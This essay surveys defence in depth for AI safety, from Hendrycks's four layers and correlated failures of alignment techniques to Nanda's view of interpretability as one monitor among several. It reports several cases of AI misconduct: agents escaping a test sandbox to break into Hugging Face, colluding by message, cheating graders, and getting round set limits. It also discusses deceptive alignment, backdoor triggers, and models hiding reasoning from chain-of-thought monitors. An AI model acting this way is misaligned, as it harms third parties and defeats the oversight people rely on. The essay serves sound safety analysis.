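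A small calculation shows how much a risk factor can matter. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the great powers become hostile to each other this century. If they do, *c* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.7; if they stay on good terms, *c* is 0.05 and *g* is 0.2. With *e* at 0.02 in both cases, the total risk is again 1 in 1,000, but 84 per cent of it comes from the hostile case. Removing the hostility would cut the risk to 1 in 5,000, even with no spending on vaccines or shelters. A planner who averaged the two values of *g*, weighted by the probability of each case, would get 0.3. The correct figure is 0.5, because most catastrophes in this example happen in the hostile case, where response is worst.

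One catastrophe can also weaken the defences against another. The paper's example is the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to Tenerife, and the crowding meant controllers could not keep taxiing aircraft off the take-off runway. Similarly, a global catastrophe that humanity would normally survive could leave it unable to survive the next.

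Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is better to work on risk factors, single dangers or whole classes of dangers. They also say nothing about how to divide money between, for example, asteroids and pandemics. Their classification does not help persuade governments to adopt a good measure when each would rather let the others pay.

The most serious limit they admit is that they have not considered how the layers affect each other. For example, travel restrictions in a pandemic strengthen response but may weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment. They might also help prevention by making it harder for terrorists to move around.

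The formula still holds under such interactions, but the halving rule does not. Suppose again that *c* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, and that half of the catastrophes come from clumsy attackers and half from skilled ones. Clumsy attackers' catastrophes go global 20 per cent of the time, and skilled attackers' 80 per cent. A new security programme stops all the clumsy attackers and none of the skilled. This halves *c* but raises *g* to 0.8, because the remaining attacks are the hardest to contain, so the total risk falls by a fifth rather than half. Safeguards often stop the easy cases first, so this could be common. Sagan's overcompensation is another interaction of this kind, since people who trust the later layers may take less care with the first.

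### Hendrycks's four layers

AI supplied one example out of five in the 2020 paper. The following year a group of machine learning researchers drew a Swiss cheese diagram for AI alone. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the work of making machine learning (ML) safe into four areas, each of which serves as a layer:

- *Robustness* means building systems that withstand attacks and unusual events. A driverless car should recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and ignore one printed on a shirt.
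- *Monitoring* means detecting misuse and finding what a model can do that its developers did not expect. For example, an attacker may have secretly trained a face-recognition lock to open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.
- *Alignment* means giving systems objectives that match what people want. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent scored highly by crashing into other boats and catching fire, without finishing the race.
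- *Systemic safety* means protecting the surroundings in which people use AI. Here the paper proposes using machine learning itself to defend computer networks and to help leaders make better decisions in a crisis.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no single area is enough. A system with well-chosen objectives may still misapply them in a situation unlike any in its training. Criminals may attack it or take over the computer it runs on. People also still need to watch for abilities nobody planned. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a 2024 paper, adopts the same four approaches.

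The researchers call their diagram "highly simplified" and the four areas "interconnected and interdependent". They meant this interdependence as a reason to work on all four, since progress in one helps the others. An anomaly detector, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour, can catch a system gaming its objective, reveal a cyberattack and trigger an emergency stop. But if all those safeguards rely on the same detector, an event it misses gets past several at once, as the flood did at Fukushima.

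The 2021 paper says little about extinction. Hendrycks later explained that much of its academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion. A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, presented the same four areas as defence in depth against existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They linked the areas to an equation from disaster planning:

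risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hendrycks's later textbook explains the terms using the example of a wet floor. The hazard depends on how slippery and how hard the floor is, exposure on how many people walk across it, and vulnerability on how easily their bones break. In AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability, while systemic safety can reduce all three. A longer version of the formula divides the result by people's ability to cope afterwards. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system, which would make the risk limitless.

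The 2020 formula multiplies three probabilities, *c*, *g* and *e*, to give another probability. The risk equation looks similar, but its multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Planners can therefore use it as a checklist of things to reduce, but not to calculate how much a safeguard would lower the risk.

### An oil engineer takes the course

Hendrycks also taught the four layers in an online ML Safety Course. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a review by one of its students, an oil and gas engineer with practical experience of industrial safety but no background in machine learning. The engineer welcomed a course built on real safety practice and agreed with its central idea that several imperfect layers can together reduce risk to a reasonably low level.

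The reviewer's main complaint was that the four layers were "rather fuzzy". The reviewer could not see how robustness differed from alignment if a robust model is one that keeps pursuing the right goals in new situations. Systemic safety includes things like a good safety culture, which help everywhere but don't prevent harm by themselves. Monitoring detects a dangerous model but doesn't keep anyone from using it. The reviewer also disputed monitoring's place in the risk equation, because it reveals hidden hazards rather than reducing people's exposure to them.

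Thomas Woodside, who had helped create parts of the course, replied in comments printed with the review that some systemic safety does stop harm directly, such as security that prevents attackers from stealing secrets or taking over a model. An anomaly detector can also stop an AI system from being used where it would be dangerous.

Both replies are fair, but they defend particular safeguards rather than the four headings. If a layer must be able to stop a harm by itself, an alarm qualifies only when someone or something acts on it, and safety culture does not qualify at all. The headings are a good way to organize research topics, but it would be a mistake to count them as four layers in a calculation.

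### Many partial safeguards or one solution

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), makes the fullest case for combining imperfect safeguards. He thinks one discovery probably can't reduce the danger to zero, although AI researchers often talk about "solving the alignment problem" as if it could. He also thinks that pursuing this goal distracts from practical measures that would lower the risk now. He argues that safety researchers should keep making systems safer, just as developers keep making them more capable without talking about "solving the intelligence problem". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the search for one extremely dependable technique the "unitary model" and also prefers several layers. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) agrees that no single brilliant idea will be enough.

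Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that no chance of extinction is tolerable, but say that attackers, rare events and unknown dangers make perfect reliability impossible. They propose measuring reliability in "nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and so on. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If catastrophes strike at random at a steady rate, each extra nine also makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, so adding another is always worthwhile.

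Hendrycks suggests that a new layer often adds about one nine of reliability by removing 90 per cent of the remaining risk. The three layers in his example are training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience" that steers it away from harming people, and using other systems to watch it for misconduct. He gives a less than 0.01 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per century as an example of a negligible risk. If the risk without safeguards were 10 per cent per century, three such layers would reduce it to 0.01 per cent.

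The calculation requires each layer to stop 90 per cent of the risk that remains after the earlier layers. A monitor may catch 90 per cent of misconduct in general but only half of what the first two layers let through, because cases that get past one safeguard tend to get past the next. If the first layer stops 90 per cent but the second and third each stop only half of what reaches them, the risk falls from 10 per cent to 0.25 per cent, which is 25 times the target. The book calls the 90 per cent figure a reasonable assumption in many cases but gives no measurements to support it.

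Hendrycks warns that layers can interfere with each other, as when someone avoids infection by avoiding company and ends up with a weaker immune system. He also says that safety engineers largely regard the Swiss cheese model, and other models that trace accidents along a chain of events, as too simple and outdated.

One of Hendrycks's examples is the *Mars Polar Lander*, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its engines were meant to switch off when sensors in the legs detected the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered the jolt as a landing, and the software shut the engines down too early. Every part worked as designed, so the crash could not be traced to a hole in any one slice. For systems like this, Hendrycks recommends looking beyond individual safeguards to the conditions around them, such as competition that tempts developers to cut corners on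 all their safeguards at once.

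## AI laboratories adopt the phrase, and critics ask whether the layers fail together

The companies that build the most capable AI models describe their safeguards as defence in depth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it among five core principles and explains it this way: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." OpenAI says it took the approach from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power.

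OpenAI builds some of these layers into training, teaching its models to keep to core safety values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable when uncertain and resist inputs designed to mislead them. Outside the model, it adds monitoring after release, information security and the study of public sources for signs of misuse. OpenAI writes that each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps", but it gives no evidence that the safeguards have different gaps. The training layers all shape the same model, so one flaw in the training could weaken several of them.

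Leonard Dung and Florian Mai note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AI safety applies the phrase to misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model's help. Anthropic took a layered approach to misuse in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with real-time filters for weapons-related requests, further monitoring and tighter security around the model. A well-trained model is one of the layers against misuse, because it can refuse to help. If the danger comes from the model's own aims, that layer has failed and only the layers outside the model remain.

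A newer use of the phrase followed a failure of this second kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and sometimes got round the limits OpenAI had set. The existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, so each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Adding more checks of the same type would not have helped. OpenAI paused staff access and rebuilt the safety system "around defense in depth and trajectory-level monitoring". The new system has a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can interrupt it, along with further training, tests based on the observed failures, and better ways for users to see what the model is doing. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour,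 and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. The designers had already studied these failures, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would catch new ones.

### The value of a flawed signal

In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued that his field should be one layer among several. Interpretability researchers try to understand AI models by studying their internal workings. A month earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed a more ambitious hope that researchers could one day examine a model as doctors examine a patient with a brain scan. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027.

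Behind such hopes lies a simple argument. A deceptive AI can tell people whatever they want to hear, but it should find its internal processing much harder to fake. Nanda had once believed this made interpretability the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He came to think that people who argued this way saw the flaws in testing a model from outside but overlooked equally deep flaws in looking inside:

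- Models spread concepts across many neurons, and the tools for separating them miss some and misdescribe others.
- Researchers have no answer key that shows what a model is really doing, so they cannot easily measure their progress.
- Alongside some tidy structure, models contain a mass of half-learned habits and special cases.
- Finding signs of deception is much easier than proving there are none. Nanda asked whether researchers would need to understand 90 per cent of a model or 99.99 per cent.
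- A capable AI might learn to arrange its internal workings so that the tools cannot read them.

Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, can also mislead testers, because models can already tell when they are being tested and may behave well for that reason. Nanda still saw promise in some of these methods, such as having a second model read the first one's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Testers can also put the same question to many copies that cannot coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. But for systems far more intelligent than people, he expected neither approach to become highly reliable, by which he meant roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He was less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

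Nanda argued that interpretability could supply a "de-correlated" signal, one that fails in different circumstances from the other methods. Suppose an existing monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases. Adding a second monitor that misses only 5 per cent, all of them cases the first also misses, would reduce the joint miss rate to 5 per cent. Adding instead a cruder monitor that misses 30 per cent, independently of the first, would reduce it to 3 per cent.

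The benefit depends on how developers connect the layers. Nanda suggested using cheap interpretability tools as a first screen and running a more expensive monitor only when they raise an alarm. This saves money, but the second monitor never checks the cases that the first screen lets through. To catch those, it would have to check at least a sample of everything.

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models to more practical uses of interpretability, which fits the modest role he had proposed for it.

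### Seven techniques and how they fail

Dung and Mai ask how far alignment methods share failure modes, the conditions in which a safeguard has a real chance of not working. Ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 1 in 10, the same as for a single technique. As with reactor layers, even a modest overlap greatly raises the chance of joint failure. If a tenth of the failures had a shared cause, it would be about 1 in 100.

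The paper compares seven techniques:

- *Human feedback.* People rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer.
- *AI feedback.* Another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation.* A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the pupil will outdo the teacher.
- *Debate.* Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
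- *Iterated amplification.* A person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one.
- *Representation engineering.* Researchers find the internal patterns that go with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- *Scientist AI.* This is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own.

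Dung and Mai judged each technique against seven failure modes. One is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves as if aligned so as to avoid correction, while holding other aims. Their published table gives these results:

| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |
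| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Strong deceptive alignment appears early in development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| Training on one narrow task causes misbehaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
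| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers cannot or will not bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure modes. They are also cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training methods. The layers that companies can most easily combine are therefore among the most likely to fail together. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Three standard kinds of safety training, including human feedback, did not remove the trigger, even when combined.

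Debate and representation engineering make a more promising pair, because each is strong where the other is weak. Debate might expose a deceptive system, and representation engineering does not depend on people being able to check difficult work. Both would still be less effective if good behaviour in training did not carry over well to new situations. Dung and Mai also know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system.

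The table and the text disagree in places, even in the published version. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deceptive alignment or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. That would give it four failure modes instead of two and weaken the paper's claim that it has among the fewest. Representation engineering is prone to dangerous generalisation according to the table and the section on that technique, but not according to the closing discussion. For Scientist AI, the text treats extreme capability as a failure mode, while the table lists it as "unclear". The technique-by-technique discussion is the better guide on all three points because it gives reasons.

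These entries are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". An entry means that a technique has some real chance of failing in a given condition, but does not indicate how large that chance is or how likely the condition is. The paper also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, so it cannot show whether training and the layers outside the model fail together. Its practical advice does not depend on the exact entries. Dung and Mai say researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual circumstances to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They also say developers should keep some methods in reserve, in case a problem such as resistance to being shut down makes the usual training unsafe.

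### When the adversary is the model

An adversary who searches for a spot where every layer is weak poses a harder problem than any entry in that table, as in computer networks. In 2025 the research group FAR.AI found that layered safeguards against misuse withstood existing attacks but often failed against an attack designed with the layers in mind. A misaligned model could search for such a spot from inside the company that built it.

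The usual reply is that a layer can be useful even if it eventually fails, because it may delay the adversary, make an attack harder or reveal it. Nanda similarly says that imperfect monitoring makes deception riskier for an AI system that attempts it. Repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, an attacker has only about a 1 in 200 chance of making 50 attempts unnoticed.

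This reply is weaker against AI agents, which can attack quickly and in large numbers. The security training organisation SANS notes that human testers who attack a network work to a schedule and an agreed scope, while AI agents have neither. It concludes that defence in depth still works but "has to hold everywhere at the same time". AI agents can also share what they learn, so if one agent gets past a layer, all the others may be able to as well.

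### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The models were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says it should never have happened.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced some layers. To measure the models' full abilities, it switched off the filters that stop customers from using them for dangerous hacking. The test also lacked the standard instructions and surrounding software that steer OpenAI's products away from harmful actions. In later experiments, these safeguards cut the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. According to OpenAI's technical report, a separate review system, in which another model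 checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

The lack of monitoring is harder to explain, because a monitor can read a model's chain of thought and alert staff without distorting a measurement of the model's skill. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its monitoring system as of late August, after investigators had learned what to look for, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

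Several warnings reached people. An OpenAI team saw agents gain forbidden access to the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm and responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Another alert on 5 July led to repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response had not understood that the agents were passing messages to each other, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

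Staff had apparently raised the problem earlier still. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives they were worried about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If so, the release schedule weakened several layers at once, as the hurried timetable did on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Outside investigators have not settled the matter. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned an analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, a period that leaves out the alarms in May and June.

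The models' own training gave some protection, but not enough. A few agents refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical", but their refusals could not stop the break-in while others were willing to continue. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action until another sent it a go-ahead, which it took as permission. The agents were not independent checks on each other, since most ran on the same model and read the same messages.

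OpenAI never had the full set of layers in place, so the incident does not show that a full set fails against capable agents. OpenAI chose to protect internal tests less than its products, and that choice removed several layers at once, making it what engineers call a common cause. The company relied most on the isolated environment in which the models ran. It had tested that environment beforehand, but the environment failed both before and after the July repairs.

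### Security failure or alignment failure

OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes it to models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Investigators also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded it.

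Some critics think OpenAI has still not gone far enough. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the company treats a deeper problem as mostly "prosaic". On this view, better containment will help only for a limited time if each new model is more capable and no better aligned.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offer what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They observe that AI safety researchers have largely seen the recent incidents as a crisis for alignment, and expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay on AI as a normal technology had emphasised established controls, such as auditing, monitoring and limited permissions, more than making models trustworthy.

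What happened in July supports part of each reading. Models that did not cheat would have had no reason to leave the test environment, and a sound environment would have contained the ones that did. Ordinary product safeguards reduced the behaviour a hundredfold, which suggests that it depended heavily on the setting. But even a much lower rate can produce an attack if a company runs enough agents, and training that rewards cheating gives every copy of a model the same tendency to cheat.

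Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to talk of "rogue" agents altogether. They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions may build the company's defence for it. The record of missing monitors and alarms that nobody acted on partly supports their objection, because people chose where the monitors ran and whether the tests continued.

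OpenAI earlier wrote of "safety through redundancy", but its technical report calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". The American nuclear regulator had added "independent" to its own definition of defence in depth more than a decade earlier. OpenAI's high-risk tests now run behind two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working towards automatic shutdown.

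It has also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training runs and tests in which its most capable models use tools. This closes the most obvious gap from July, but it makes many safeguards depend on models writing down what they intend. The July models wrote down their intentions very openly, even when they were trying to deceive the test's automatic graders. If later models learned to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, the monitors could fail in training and testing at the same time.
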